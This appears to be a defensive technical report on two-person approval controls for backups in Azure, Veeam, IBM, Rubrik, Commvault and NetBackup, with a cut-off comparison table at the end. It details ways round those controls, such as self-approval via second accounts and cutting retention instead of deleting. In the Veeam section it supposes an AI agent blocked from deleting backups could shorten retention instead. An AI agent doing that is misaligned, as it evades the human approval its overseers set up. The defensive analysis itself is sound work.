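PIM doesn't let people approve their own requests. Microsoft states this rule for directory roles, and also bars service principals, the identities that software uses, from approving requests. For Azure resource roles, an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025) attributes a customer's error message to the same rule, which applies even if the requester is on the list of approvers.

The rule applies to accounts, however, and one person can have two. Microsoft's training page allows this in small organisations, where the same person may be both backup administrator and security administrator if they use separate accounts. This gives some protection against an intruder, who has to steal two logins. But nobody else reviews the request, so the arrangement is not a two-person rule in practice and does not protect against the account owner's own mistakes or dishonesty.

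PIM improves on many approval systems by not requiring approvers to have any role on the guard. A company can therefore appoint someone who understands the backups and can refuse a request, but can't delete the guard or exempt operations from it. Only people with the Owner or User Access Administrator role on the guard can change the approval settings, and they need as much protection as the approvers do.

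### When nobody is set as approver

The most dangerous setting is PIM's approval requirement, which a security administrator can overlook. PIM has no default approvers, and making someone eligible for a role does not by itself require approval. Microsoft warns in the configuration guide that if nobody sets up approval, PIM grants every request automatically. The backup administrator can then click "Activate" and hold the role for a limited time without anyone else's involvement. A thief with the administrator's login can do the same, so Resource Guard only adds one more step to the attack.

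A company could operate without an approver for years and not notice. Microsoft strongly recommends testing a new guard by attempting a protected operation and confirming that Azure blocks it. Azure will block the operation even if there is no approver, because the administrator hasn't activated the role yet. An administrator can find the problem by requesting the role and checking whether the request waits for approval.

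Microsoft's own instructions could also lead an administrator to make this mistake. In the half of the guide on Backup vaults, the reader makes the backup administrator eligible for the Backup MUA Operator role. The next part then explains how to require approval for the Contributor role. In PIM, one role's settings don't affect another's, so somebody who follows these steps exactly would require approval for a role the backup administrator isn't eligible for, and leave approval automatic for the role that administrator will actually use. The reference to Contributor looks like text left over from when that was the role to grant temporarily, since the half on Recovery Services vaults names the right one.

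Resources don't inherit approval settings from their subscription. If an administrator requires approval for the Backup MUA Operator role across the subscription but makes the requester eligible for it on the guard itself, the guard's settings apply, and they may not name an approver.

### Three places to put the guard

A company can keep the guard in the vault's subscription, in another subscription of the same tenant, or in another tenant. Microsoft rates the isolation between the two administrators as least, medium and maximum respectively, and setup gets harder in the same order. With a second tenant, the company has a second directory to run, in which the backup administrator is a guest.

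The table relates those ratings to the rights an intruder might hold. It assumes that PIM requires approval and that nobody holds the operator role at the time of the attack.

| Intruder's rights | Guard in same subscription | Guard in another subscription | Guard in another tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup Contributor on the vault | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Owner of the vault's subscription | Fails | Stands | Stands |
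| Global Administrator of the vault's tenant | Fails | Fails | Stands, if the tenants are really separate |

The attacker in the Contoso exercise had the Backup Contributor role, which allows its holder to manage and delete backups. Even the simplest placement of the guard protects against that role. An Owner of the subscription, however, has every right over a guard inside it. The last row is less obvious, because Global Administrator is a role in the directory of users and gives no access to Azure resources by itself. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* explains that a Global Administrator can change one setting to become User Access Administrator over every subscription in the tenant, and can then give anyone any role, including themselves. Microsoft provides this so that a company can recover a subscription that its users have lost access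 to.

### Storm-0501 as a test

The extortion group Storm-0501 used that route. According to Microsoft's August 2025 account, the group held Global Administrator in one of the victim's tenants, made itself User Access Administrator over all of that tenant's Azure subscriptions, and then assigned itself Owner of each one. It mapped the victim's data stores and their protections before it began deleting. Microsoft's account doesn't mention a Resource Guard, so how well one would have worked has to be inferred from the permissions.

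A guard in the vault's own subscription would not have stopped the group, because the group owned the subscription. Microsoft's "medium" isolation, which puts the guard in another subscription of the same tenant, would have added very little protection, because the group owned those subscriptions too. As Owner, it could have given itself the operator role or deleted the approval requirement from PIM, without deceiving an approver or even sending a request.

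A guard in another tenant could have remained in place, since a Global Administrator's power to take over subscriptions is limited to their own directory. Microsoft's advice on protecting backup data recommends this placement and says that stolen credentials in the main tenant can't perform protected operations unless a security administrator in the second tenant explicitly approves. That isn't always true. The group could presumably have used its backdoor to sign in as the backup administrator and send an ordinary-looking request to the second tenant, unless that tenant imposed login conditions the group couldn't meet. If no approver was configured, PIM would have granted the request immediately. Otherwise, the outcome would have depended on whether the approver phoned the real administrator to check.

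An approver who was a guest from the main tenant would not have stopped the group, because it could have signed in as that person too.

The victim had several tenants because its subsidiaries each ran their own, and the group had been active in systems connected to two of them. It gained full control of one tenant, but its attempts to sign in to the other as privileged users failed. A guard in the second tenant would probably have survived, though by a narrower margin than the word "maximum" suggests. Microsoft advises companies to give their most powerful administrators cloud accounts with no ties to the on-premises directory. This seems close to essential for a tenant that holds a guard, since otherwise an intruder in the company's ordinary network may be able to reach the accounts in both tenants.

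Even a Resource Guard that remained in place would have saved only part of the data, because the backup containers were the only things the group deleted that were inside a vault. In all the group's Azure campaigns that Microsoft investigated, it concentrated on storage accounts, which a Resource Guard does not cover.

### Source data and leftover roles

Microsoft explicitly says that Resource Guard covers only operations on backups in the vault, not actions taken directly on the source data. An administrator with the necessary rights can delete a running database without anyone else's approval. This limit is reasonable because the company can restore the database if good backups remain. However, Resource Guard doesn't protect against an outage, or against an intruder who copies the data and threatens to publish it. It also doesn't protect snapshots stored outside the vault, even if staff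 think of them as backups.

The other weakness, which grows over time, is that the backup administrator may keep the role after the approved period ends. PIM removes it automatically, but Microsoft also lets companies grant it by hand, and then the security administrator has to remember to remove it. If they forget, the backup administrator's deletions keep working without an error message. The backup administrator is best placed to notice, but no longer has to ask for approval. Microsoft advises setting start and end dates on every assignment and periodically reviewing which ones are active. Another easy check is for the backup administrator to try a protected operation on a disposable test backup every month, when no request is open. If it succeeds, somebody has left a role in place.

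## Four-eyes approval in Veeam and IBM backup software

Veeam and IBM sell backup software that companies run on their own servers. In both products, when someone tries to delete something, the software holds the deletion in a queue and runs it only if someone else approves it. Each approval covers one operation, whereas an approval in Azure gives the requester hours of wider permission. However, some destructive changes never enter the queue, and one person can sometimes approve their own request by creating a second account.

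### How Veeam's queue works

Veeam added four-eyes authorization to its main product, Veeam Backup & Replication, in version 12.1. Seget described it in December 2023 in *Veeam 12.1 Four-Eyes Authorization*. Veeam's version 13 manual, *Four-Eyes Authorization*, explains the procedure. When a backup administrator tries to delete backup data, the request appears in a list of pending approvals, and the software emails the people on the company's notification list. Someone else with the Backup Administrator or Security Administrator role then approves or rejects it. Requesters can reject their own requests but can't approve them.

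The software rejects a request if nobody responds within seven days by default, and the company can set this limit from 1 to 30 days. According to the software company StarWind, an approved operation runs immediately, so the requester can't save an approval for later. If another job is using the backup at that moment, the deletion fails and an administrator has to deal with the request again.

Veeam requires approval for these operations:

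- deleting backup files or snapshots, or the records of backups that are no longer available
- removing a backup repository, which is the storage where Veeam keeps backups
- adding, changing or deleting users and user groups
- turning multi-factor login on or off for everyone, or resetting it for one person
- changing the automatic logoff setting
- removing cloud repositories or service providers, and deleting backup files, in Veeam's system for renting out backup storage
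- turning off four-eyes authorization

The rules on users and logins protect the approval process, because someone who steals one backup administrator's login still needs a colleague's approval to add another administrator or reset a colleague's second factor.

In an earlier edition of Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization*, only backup administrators could approve requests. Security administrators can now approve them too, so a company can choose an approver outside the backup team, who has less reason than a teammate to approve a request without scrutiny.

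### What the approver sees, and bulk approval

Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization Request Expired* includes a sample log entry that lists the operation as "Delete backup VM01" and gives the account that requested it. *Four-Eyes Authorization Request Approved* shows that the log also records the approver's account if someone approves the request. The entry identifies the backup, which is more than Azure's approvers get, but this helps only if the approver knows what VM01 does.

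The request record that Veeam makes available to other programs contains a name, a description, the requester, the status and the relevant times. It has no separate field for the requester's reason or the number of recovery points affected. Without a reason field, a requester has less opportunity to reassure the approver with a plausible story, but the approver also has no explanation to check against the operation. An approver who wants to know why the VM01 backup should be deleted has to ask, preferably by phoning the requester, since a thief may be using the account.

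Approvers can also approve several requests at once. Suppose an administrator submits 20 deletion requests after moving servers to new hardware, and one of them is for the payroll server's backups. An approver who checks five at random and then approves all 20 has a 25% chance of checking the payroll request. A dishonest administrator could wait for a large clean-up and add a harmful deletion to it. Veeam's instructions describe no setting that forces approvers to approve requests one at a time, so a company that wants this has to make it a rule for staff.

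### Shortening retention

In 2023, before the feature existed, Stumpf asked Veeam to require two people for manually deleting backups and for reducing retention or the immutability period (*2-person-rule & notification for critical config changes*). He pointed out that intruders sometimes have access for weeks or months before they encrypt anything.

Veeam's four-eyes approval covered deletion in version 12.1. Version 13.1, announced on 30 July 2026 (kirststoner12, 2026, *Veeam Backup & Replication 13.1*), extended it to immutability. According to *Backup Repositories* in Veeam's release notes, a second person must now approve reducing or disabling the immutability period when four-eyes approval is on. This applies to hardened repositories, which are locked-down Linux servers for storing backups, and to Linux repositories with a more flexible form of immutability.

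Neither Veeam's version 13 manual nor its 13.1 notes on repositories list shortening a backup job's retention among the operations that need approval. The operation types listed for the log don't include it either, though they do include a category for "other operations". A company should therefore assume that one administrator can shorten a job's retention alone, unless a test on its own system shows otherwise.

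An administrator can shorten retention in Veeam by changing one number. Veeam's *Step 2. Edit Job Name and Retention Settings* tells the administrator to enter how many days to keep restore points (Veeam's term for recovery points), after which the software removes them. The number of backups lost when retention is cut depends mainly on immutability. A Veeam product manager told Stumpf that hardened repositories keep backups immutable for at least seven days, even if the job's retention is shorter. If someone cut retention from 30 days to 3 on a repository with that minimum, the software would keep roughly the last seven daily backups and delete the other 23. With 30 days of immutability, all 30 would survive for the time being. Without immutability, only about three would.

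Shortening the immutability period is a slower attack. In *Extend hardened repository retention*, a Veeam product manager told Jonsson that a shorter period does not affect restore points that are already immutable. An intruder who cut the period from 30 days to 7 would have to wait about a month until only the last week's backups were protected. The kind of intruder Stumpf described has that much time, so the approval that Veeam added for this change in 13.1 is still useful.

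Veeam's staff have also recommended four-eyes authorization for a problem that it may not solve. In *Feature Request*, Miller described a customer who wants to keep backups for 15 years. Miller worried that someone might delete them manually, or change the job's long-term retention settings by mistake and cause Veeam's automatic clean-up to delete old backups. A product manager suggested four-eyes authorization, because two people would then have to make a mistake. This is true of manual deletion, but according to the documented list of operations that need approval, one person's mistake in the job settings would still be enough.

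Changes to encryption keys are another gap. When Sorrentino asked in *Feature request* for these changes to require approval, a product manager replied that the first version was mainly for deletions and that later versions might cover more.

### Scripts and AI agents

When four-eyes authorization is on, Veeam blocks deletions attempted through PowerShell (a scripting tool), the REST API (the interface that other programs use) and Enterprise Manager (a web portal), without sending them to an approver. A script or AI agent therefore can't delete a backup, or request its deletion, through these routes. An AI agent that operates an administrator's screen could presumably still submit a request.

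Programs can't approve requests in Veeam. When Novak asked in *Four-eyes powershell authorization* for a way to approve them by script, Veeam's staff replied that this would give attackers another way in and defeat the purpose of the feature, which is to make a person accountable for a "manual informed approval". The API for version 13.1 lets programs read approval events, but Veeam lists no command for approving or rejecting them.

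The block causes problems for companies that automate their clean-up. In *Four-Eyes Authorization with Enterprise Manager*, Henke describes running backups for other companies, whose staff delete old ones through a portal. After he turned the feature on, their deletions failed with a message that four-eyes authorization was enabled. Veeam noted his request for a proper approval route but did not promise to add one. A provider in that position may decide to turn the feature off.

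Veeam says the block applies to deletions, but the same API also has a command for editing jobs. An AI agent that can't delete old backups to free up space could presumably shorten the job's retention instead, and the next clean-up would then delete them. The safest course is to give the agent a login that can't edit jobs.

Version 13.1 has its own AI agent, which can control jobs and manage repositories. Veeam says that approval controls apply to everything the agent does, but doesn't say whether the person who requests an action can also approve it. If they can, the control is only a confirmation prompt, with no review by a second person.

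### A company with one administrator

Veeam tells customers to have at least two eligible administrators before they turn on four-eyes authorization. In *Four-Eyes authorization cannot be unchecked*, Stibor describes turning it on as an experiment with only one. The software let him, although Veeam's staff said a check should have prevented this. He then couldn't turn the feature off or add a second administrator, because both changes needed a second administrator's approval. He was using the free edition, and Veeam's support team rejected his case.

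A company with two administrators can end up in the same position when one of them leaves, so three is a safer minimum. If each colleague has an 80% chance of being available, having two colleagues instead of one raises the requester's chance of getting an answer from 80% to 96%. The third administrator doesn't add another check, because one approval is still enough.

Veeam's suggested workaround was to create a new Windows user on the backup server and add it to the server's Administrators group. Members of that group have full access to Veeam even if someone has removed the group from Veeam's own list of users. The new account could then approve the request to turn the feature off.

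An attacker who controls Windows on that server could do the same. The approval rule for new users covers only accounts added inside Veeam, so a person with administrator rights over the machine can create their own approver. Veeam says four-eyes authorization can't protect the backups if the backup server is compromised.

An attacker with that much control may not need an approver. In *Four-Eyes Authorization* on Veeam's forum, Greg asked what would stop someone from deleting backup files directly from the disk attached to his server. Another user answered that the feature covers only actions inside Veeam, and that Greg needed immutable backups for the rest. Veeam won't delete an immutable file even after approval.

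The same thread contains a good reason to test the feature before relying on it. A user named Paul set the time limit to one day, requested the deletion of a backup file and told his colleagues not to respond. The request took almost two days to expire, and the file appeared to have been deleted anyway. Veeam confirmed that the software should treat expired requests as rejected. The feature worked properly when Paul repeated the test, but nobody in the thread explained the first result.

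### IBM's command approval

IBM Storage Protect, formerly Spectrum Protect, has had a similar queue called command approval since version 8.1.9, according to IBM's *Enable the command approval feature to require authorization for restricted commands*. The feature is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, 18 restricted commands wait for approval, and the server rejects any not approved within 72 hours. Approved commands run immediately.

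The commands come from IBM's *SET COMMANDAPPROVAL (Specifies whether command approval is required)*, grouped here by what they do.

| Effect | Restricted commands |
|---|---|
| Delete backups, or retire data or machines so that backups can expire | DELETE FILESPACE, DELETE VOLUME, DELETE BACKUPSET, DELETE RETSET, DEACTIVATE DATA, DECOMMISSION NODE, DECOMMISSION VM |
| Change how long the server keeps backups | ACTIVATE POLICYSET, DELETE MGMTCLASS, UPDATE BACKUPSET, UPDATE RETSET, RELEASE RETSET |
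| Check stored data, with the option of removing damaged data | AUDIT CONTAINER, AUDIT VOLUME |
| Change how long the server keeps its own logs | SET ACTLOGRETENTION, SET SUMMARYRETENTION |
| Turn off command approval, or exempt approvers from it | SET COMMANDAPPROVAL OFF, SET APPROVERSREQUIREAPPROVAL OFF |

The list describes a release earlier than version 8.2.0, which IBM released in December 2025 (IBM, 2025). Users of 8.2.0 should check the list against their own server.

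IBM sensibly includes the commands for the server's logs among those that need approval. IBM's *QUERY PENDINGCMD (Display a list of commands that are pending approval)* explains that SET SUMMARYRETENTION controls how long the server keeps the history of approval requests. A dishonest administrator therefore needs approval to shorten that history.

IBM's software requires approval for some changes to retention. A retention set is a group of backups that the server keeps for a stated period, and the UPDATE RETSET command changes that period. The server holds the command for approval only if the new period is shorter, so staff can extend retention without waiting. The approver can compare the new period with the old one.

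Approval is less clear for ordinary backups, whose retention is set in a "copy group", as the syntax in IBM's *UPDATE COPYGROUP (Update a backup copy group)* shows. The command that changes this setting is not restricted. However, IBM's *UPDATE COPYGROUP (Update a copy group)* says that the change takes effect only when someone activates the policy set that contains the copy group. Activation is restricted, so a cut from 30 days to 3 does need approval, but the command that needs approval names only the policy set. The new retention period appears in an earlier command that nobody had to approve.

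An approver who knows the product can look up the copy group before agreeing. But the requester could presumably edit the copy group again between the check and the approval, because the approved command activates whatever the policy set contains when it runs.

### Who can become an IBM approver

IBM's *Managing command approval* explains that any administrator can be an approver, whatever their other rights. As in Azure, a company can therefore appoint someone who can refuse a deletion but can't carry one out. In Veeam, every approver also has a powerful role that a thief would want. But IBM's rule also lets a company choose an approver who doesn't know what activating a policy set does. Approvers can see the command's name, the account that issued it and a request number, among other details. They don't have to give a reason for their decision, and IBM's sample reason is "Approved by Team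 XYZ."

By default, approvers need a different approver for their own commands. But the commands that create and change administrator accounts don't require approval, and an administrator with system privilege, the highest level, can make anyone an approver. That administrator could register a second account as an approver, issue a deletion from the first account and approve it from the second. The server sends a message when someone changes the approval settings, and IBM suggests setting up an alert for it. An alert might help catch the culprit, but the deletion could finish before anyone read it.

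A customer asked IBM to close this gap (IBM Ideas Portal, *Add additional commands to IBM Spectrum Protect's command approval infustructure*, 2020), and IBM marked the request for future consideration. Another customer wanted to choose which commands need approval (IBM Ideas Portal, *customize commandapproval commands*, 2021). One commenter objected that an attacker would take the most destructive commands off the list. Another replied that the list would be as safe as it is now if changing it also needed approval. That is true only if the attacker can't create an approver, so IBM would need to restrict the account commands first.

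*Use the built in 'four-eye' principle to avoid unwanted dataloss* (Lindström, 2021), published on IBM's community site, recommends command approval as protection against mistakes, rogue administrators and hackers. It is best suited to preventing mistakes. IBM's manual describes it mainly as a way to stop inexperienced administrators from losing data and to give experienced ones a peer review. Neither use requires the software to withstand someone trying to bypass it.

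IBM's software also handles scripts differently from Veeam's. An IBM defect report describes audit commands from scripts and schedules waiting in the approval queue, even on servers where the administrator should have been exempt. If an AI agent issued a restricted command through a script, a person might therefore have to decide whether to approve it, whereas Veeam would refuse it outright. IBM advises against using scripts with command approval. Approvers in IBM's software approve requests by typing a command, so an agent with an approver's login could probably do the same.

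## Quorum approval at Rubrik, Commvault and NetBackup

Rubrik, Commvault and Cohesity make backup systems for large organisations. Cohesity now sells NetBackup too, formerly a Veritas product. Like Veeam's and IBM's software, these products hold a protected operation until someone approves it. Rubrik and Commvault also let the customer set the quorum, the number of approvers needed, which is one by default in both. A higher quorum protects less than it seems to, because Rubrik, Commvault and NetBackup all let a company exempt some accounts from approval, and Rubrik lets software be the approver.

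### How a request moves through Rubrik

Rubrik's customers manage their backups through a web service called Rubrik Security Cloud. According to *Quorum Authorization*, Rubrik's guide for programmers, when a user tries a protected operation there, the service holds the operation and marks the request as pending. It runs the operation once enough approvers agree, and discards the request if an approver denies it or the time limit passes. Each customer sets the time limit, which is 24 hours in the guide's example. Another setting, 8 hours in the example, appears to limit how long an approved operation can wait before it runs.

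Rubrik's protected operations include deleting snapshots (copies of the data at one moment), pausing backups, and changing archive locations, the approval rules or an "SLA domain". An SLA domain is a policy that sets how often Rubrik backs up a group of systems, how long it keeps the copies and where it archives them. Cutting retention from 30 days to 3 requires editing the SLA domain, so Rubrik can require approval for this change, which is missing from Veeam's list.

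A company writes policies that set where approval applies. A policy can cover named objects such as a payroll database, everything on one cluster of Rubrik servers, everything under one SLA domain, or system operations such as removing a cluster. A policy for a whole cluster also covers databases added later, but a policy for named objects must be edited to include them. If a policy follows an SLA domain, moving a database to another domain could remove it from the policy, so a company should test whether such a move needs approval.

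Each policy has its own quorum. The default is one approval from someone other than the requester, and a company could keep that for test servers and require two for payroll. Rubrik warns that a program updating a policy must always supply the quorum, because leaving it out has undefined results. A script that omits the quorum when renaming a policy might therefore change how many people have to approve a deletion.

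The request record in Rubrik's guide contains the requester's name and email address, the rule the request triggered (such as "DELETE_SNAPSHOT"), the relevant policies and eligible approvers, the time limits, and any comments. It also shows whether one more approval could complete the quorum. This information might make the last approver more careful, but it could also encourage earlier approvers to shirk in the way Sagan describes.

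The example record doesn't include the name of the snapshot, the number of recovery points affected, or the old and new retention periods. Rubrik's own web pages may show more. But a company that builds its approval screen from this example would leave out most of what an approver needs to recognise a bad request.

### When the approver is a service account

Rubrik explicitly allows a service account, which is a login used by software, to approve a request just as a person can. Veeam doesn't let programs approve requests, because it wants a person to be accountable for each decision.

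Rubrik's main example is a link to ServiceNow, which many companies use to manage IT requests. ServiceNow regularly checks Rubrik for pending requests and creates an approval record for each one. A person reads the record and clicks "Approve" or "Deny", and ServiceNow passes the decision to Rubrik through a service account. The record contains the requester's name, the type of operation and the request's ID, so an approver would learn that a colleague wants to delete a snapshot, but not which one, unless the company adds that information.

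Suppose Anna requests a deletion and Ben approves it in ServiceNow. Rubrik's log shows a request from Anna and an approval from the service account. Ben's name appears only if ServiceNow writes it in the optional comment field, which Rubrik recommends using for this purpose.

The log could look the same even if Ben had never seen the request. A ServiceNow administrator could change the automation to approve everything and fill in Ben's name. A thief with the service account's credentials could send the approval directly and type the same comment. Anna could approve her own request if ServiceNow allowed it, because Rubrik would record two different accounts. Rubrik's log shows only that two accounts took part, so the company has to rely on its ServiceNow settings for evidence that two people were involved.

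Raising the quorum may not help much. Rubrik doesn't explain how a single service account could supply two approvals. A company might add another service account to supply the second, but if ServiceNow controls both accounts, anyone who controls ServiceNow can supply both approvals.

The link does have advantages, because people tend to respond faster in a tool they already use, and a ServiceNow record can hold evidence such as confirmation from the server's owner that it is no longer needed. A company could keep most of these benefits by using ServiceNow to notify approvers and collect evidence, but requiring approvers to sign in to Rubrik to approve.

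Each Rubrik policy can also exempt specific service accounts from approval. This is convenient for a script that deletes old test backups every night, but anyone who steals the script's credentials gets the exemption too. If an AI agent uses an exempt account, nobody reviews the deletions it makes under that policy. Rubrik's *Zero Trust Data Security™ Best Practices* tells customers to give each application its own service account with as few permissions as possible. Separate accounts would at least stop one script's exemption from covering others.

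### Rubrik's retention lock

Rubrik has a much stricter control for retention, called SLA Retention Lock. With the lock on, even the most powerful administrator can't reduce retention, remove systems from the SLA domain, redirect the domain's archives or delete the domain. Rubrik says that to use the lock, a customer appoints at least two company officials who can authorize changes. These officials go through a vetting process that ends with signed authorization letters.

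To shorten retention later, the company has to contact Rubrik's support staff, who send a change request to the officials through approved contacts. Rubrik's staff make the change only after both officials authorize it. Lengthening retention doesn't need the officials' authorization. Rubrik gives the example of an attacker who tries to cut retention from three years to one day. With daily backups, that would reduce about 1,095 recovery points to one.

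This gives much better evidence that two people agreed than the ServiceNow link does. The company chooses the two people in advance, and an intruder who controls every administrator account still can't make the change through the product. The intruder would have to impersonate both officials to Rubrik's staff. How hard that is depends on how the staff check signatures, which Rubrik doesn't explain. If they rely on email and the intruder can read the officials' mail, the lock may be weaker than it looks.

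Rubrik's staff can check that the right people signed, but they probably can't tell whether the company still needs three years of backups.

### Commvault's approval rules

When someone starts an operation, Commvault's multi-person authorization intercepts it and emails the approvers. Commvault's *FAQ for Multi-Person Authorization* lists the defaults as one approval, a ten-day time limit, and approvers from the "master" group of administrators. A company can choose another group. As in IBM's software, the members of that group need no other special permissions.

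By default, Commvault sends the approval email on behalf of the requester. This is unfortunate because it gets approvers used to acting on emails that seem to come from a colleague. Requests to delete a server have an optional reason field that the approver can read. A reason such as "replaced in March" gives the approver something to check with the server's owner, but someone using a stolen login can type the same thing.

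Commvault does more than IBM to stop an administrator from creating a second account and using it as an approver. Commvault's *authorization operations associated with get and process authorization* lists changes to an approver group among the operations that can require approval. New members also have to wait 24 hours before they can approve anything, which helps only if a colleague checks the group in that time and notices an unfamiliar name.

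Administrators can't delete the approval rules, but with another administrator's approval they can turn them off for 24 hours, after which the rules come back on automatically. If the approver accepts "maintenance" as a reason for turning off the rule on deleting servers, administrators can delete servers without review for a day. Azure has a similar problem, since approval for one deletion can allow hours of wider access.

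Most of Commvault's approval rules have a list of excluded users and groups who can skip approval. The rule for deleting jobs, which are individual runs of a backup, has another gap because it applies to members of the master group only if the company selects that option. Otherwise, the company's most powerful administrators, whose logins a thief would most want, can presumably delete these backups alone.

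Many companies use Commvault through a service provider, which manages backups for several customers. Commvault gives new customers of these providers seven days to appoint approvers and set exclusions before it enforces approval. Commvault's *Multi-Person Authorization for Companies* also lists seven kinds of deletion for which a provider can make approval optional. If the provider does so, customers can carry out those deletions without approval unless they opt in, so they should check what their provider has chosen.

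### Who approves removing Commvault's lock

Commvault's Compliance Lock setting protects stored backups from early deletion. In the company's cloud service, turning it off requires two levels of approval. If the customer has no service provider, the second-level request goes to a group of approvers that Commvault configures. Rubrik's staff change a locked retention period themselves, whereas Commvault describes this group only as approving the request.

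When a Commvault customer has a service provider, by default the customer's approvers decide first and the provider's approvers decide second. An intruder who controls the customer's accounts would still need the provider's approval. But the provider can choose to handle the first approval itself, and Commvault's software then grants the second automatically. The request nominally still has two levels of approval, but only the provider has considered it, and the customer's approvers may never have seen it.

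An outside approver can stop an intruder who has taken over the customer's accounts, but may know little about the customer's data. Before approving a request, the approver should phone someone the customer has named in advance, using a number that didn't come from the request.

### The many ways to shorten retention

Commvault has a separate approval rule for changes to retention. Its *Dual Approval for Retention and Copy Configuration Changes* gives an unusually complete list of the settings that can reduce the number of recovery points. Only some of these settings refer to days. The table groups the settings and explains their likely effects.

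| Change | What the company could lose |
|---|---|
| Fewer days of retention, or a fixed period instead of an infinite one | Backups older than the new limit |
| Fewer retention cycles (a cycle is a full backup and the backups that build on it) | The oldest cycles |
| Removing or shortening an extended retention rule | Full backups kept for the long term |
| Changing an extended rule to keep full backups less often, such as monthly instead of daily | Most of the backups in between |
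| Turning a copy into a "spool" copy, which holds data temporarily until the system copies it elsewhere | The backups stored in that copy |
| Fewer snapshot recovery points | The oldest snapshots |
| Switching between keeping a number of snapshots and keeping a period of backups | Depends on how often the system takes snapshots |

Suppose an extended rule keeps a daily full backup for a year, which gives 365 recovery points. If someone changes "daily" to "monthly" and the system applies this to existing backups, 12 remain. "Quarterly" would leave 4 and "yearly" 1. The retention period is still a year in each case, so an approver who checks only the number of days would see nothing wrong.

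Switching a retention setting between days and snapshots can be just as deceptive. If a system takes a snapshot every hour and keeps each for 30 days, it holds 720 snapshots. A new setting of "30 snapshots" sounds similar but keeps only the last 30 hours. With weekly snapshots, 30 snapshots go back about seven months, so switching to 30 days leaves only four or five. Commvault sensibly requires approval for the switch in both directions.

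For copies with Compliance Lock, approval also covers changes that affect which backups reach the copy. These include choosing a different source copy, changing the start date for copying, copying the last full backup of a period instead of the first, taking yearly backups instead of monthly ones, and disabling the copy. These changes need not delete anything, but if someone disables a copy with one year of retention, its existing backups can expire normally over the next year while no new ones replace them.

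By default, Commvault requires approval for retention cuts only on copies associated with Air Gap Protect, its cloud storage service. A company has to turn on an extra setting to protect its other copies. Commvault also has a general approval rule for updating a "storage policy copy", which might apply to some of the same changes, but Commvault doesn't explain how the two rules overlap. A company can test this by shortening the retention of a disposable backup.

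The list is also useful to companies that don't use Commvault, because an administrator can try the equivalent of each change on another product.

### NetBackup's tickets

In NetBackup, a stored backup is called an "image" and deleting one is called "expiring" it. When approval is on and a user tries to expire an image, the software creates a ticket. Cohesity's *multiperson authorization process with respect to roles* explains that an approver reviews the details and approves or rejects the ticket. If it is approved, NetBackup schedules the operation. Nobody can approve their own ticket, even with the highest administrator role. One role only allows people to handle tickets, so approvers don't need the right to delete images.

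An approver has to open the ticket and enter its ID before deciding, according to Cohesity's *Manage multiperson authorization tickets*. This makes it harder to approve 20 requests at once, which Veeam allows with one click. But an approver can still copy the ID without understanding the request.

Tickets expire after 72 hours by default, and a company can set the limit anywhere from 24 to 168 hours. According to Cohesity's *Schedule expiration and purging of multiperson authorization tickets*, NetBackup removes finished tickets after another 72 hours by default, which a company can extend to as long as 30 days. If someone discovers a bad deletion a month later, the ticket will probably be gone and investigators will have to rely on the audit report. Changing how long NetBackup keeps audit records is also a protected operation.

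Cohesity's *NetBackup operations that need multiperson authorization* lists many operations besides deletion. A company can require tickets for moving an image's expiry date earlier, removing a hold that prevents an image from expiring, changing encryption keys, creating API keys (credentials that let programs use NetBackup), turning off anomaly detection, and changing multi-factor login. The breadth helps because an intruder can weaken a backup system in many ways before deleting anything. It may also produce so many routine tickets that approvers start approving them without review.

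Removing a retention lock from "write once, read many" (WORM) storage, which is meant to make backups immutable, also requires an approval ticket. Some of these locks can therefore be removed with one colleague's consent. A company should check whether its own storage allows this before treating those backups as impossible to delete.

NetBackup 11.0 and later can also require a ticket for changes to backup policies. According to Cohesity's *Configure multiperson authorization*, nobody can perform other operations on a policy while a ticket for it is pending. This restriction addresses a weakness in IBM's software, where a requester may be able to change the underlying settings after the approver has checked them.

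### Retention changes and deletions without a ticket

NetBackup's approval rule for deleting images doesn't cover all the ways to shorten retention. NetBackup uses numbered retention levels, each of which stands for a period. Cohesity says that even when deleting images requires approval, nobody needs a ticket to change a level's period, or to choose a different level in a backup policy or a storage lifecycle policy (a plan for storing and copying backups). The separate rule for policy changes presumably covers choosing a different level in a backup policy, but it is less likely to cover changing a level's period.

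The damage may be gradual, since changing an existing image's expiry time is a separate operation that does need a ticket. Suppose the company makes daily backups, and an intruder changes a retention level from 30 days to 1. If existing images keep their old expiry dates, 16 of the original 30 will remain after two weeks, plus the latest new one. After a month, only the latest will remain. An intruder could wait that long, but the company would have several weeks to notice that its newest backups are disappearing early.

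Some database backup tools keep their own catalogue of backups and ask NetBackup to expire images so that the two catalogues match. Cohesity's *About multiperson authorization* says that these requests can bypass approval, so a database administrator, or someone using that person's login, might be able to delete backups without a NetBackup approver. Cohesity points Oracle users to instructions for preventing this, which they should follow.

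### Users who don't need approval in NetBackup

A company can exempt individual users, but not groups, from NetBackup's approval rules. Cohesity's *Add exempted users* says exempted users are generally scripts or other automated users. No one is exempt by default, and Cohesity recommends keeping it that way. It warns that if a hacker takes over an exempt account, the approval process "can be of no use" against that user.

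Even an exempt user needs a ticket to change the approval settings, the global security settings or the anomaly detection settings. An intruder with an exempt account could delete images without approval but couldn't use the account to turn off approval for everyone else.

Exemptions existed before version 11.0, since Veritas' *NetBackup™ Web UI Administrator's Guide* for version 10.3.0.1 has a section on them. From 11.0, a company can limit an exemption to a particular operation, action and time frame. For example, it could let a script expire images during a weekend migration and require approval again on Monday. That is much safer than a permanent exemption, although the script could still delete every image it can reach during the weekend.

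### Cohesity's own quorum groups

Cohesity has a separate approval feature for its original backup platform. A set number of people in a quorum group must approve an operation within a time limit, and the operation runs as soon as they do (Cohesity, 2026). *Defending Against Ransomware with AWS and Cohesity FortKnox*, by Galang and Chanchlani, says that at least two members must approve, and gives an example in which every member has to agree before anyone can restore data from FortKnox, a vault that Cohesity runs in Amazon's cloud. Customers can also use quorum groups for changes to backup policies and user access.

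The platform also has a lock called DataLock. Cohesity says no user can shorten the lock on a backup once it is set, so approvers have no such request to consider. Users with a special security role can still change the lock for future backups.

Since version 6.8 of Cohesity's platform, a customer's employees, however many agree, cannot carry out sensitive support operations through a remote command line without one-time approval from Cohesity's support staff. This could stop an intruder who holds all of the customer's passwords. According to Cohesity (2025), its own staff's access to FortKnox is read-only and also needs quorum approval.

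### The three products compared

The table compares the approval features of Rubrik, Commvault and NetBackup. It leaves out Rubrik's retention lock and the extra approvals for Commvault's Compliance Lock.

| | Rubrik | Commvault | NetBackup |
|---|---|---|---|
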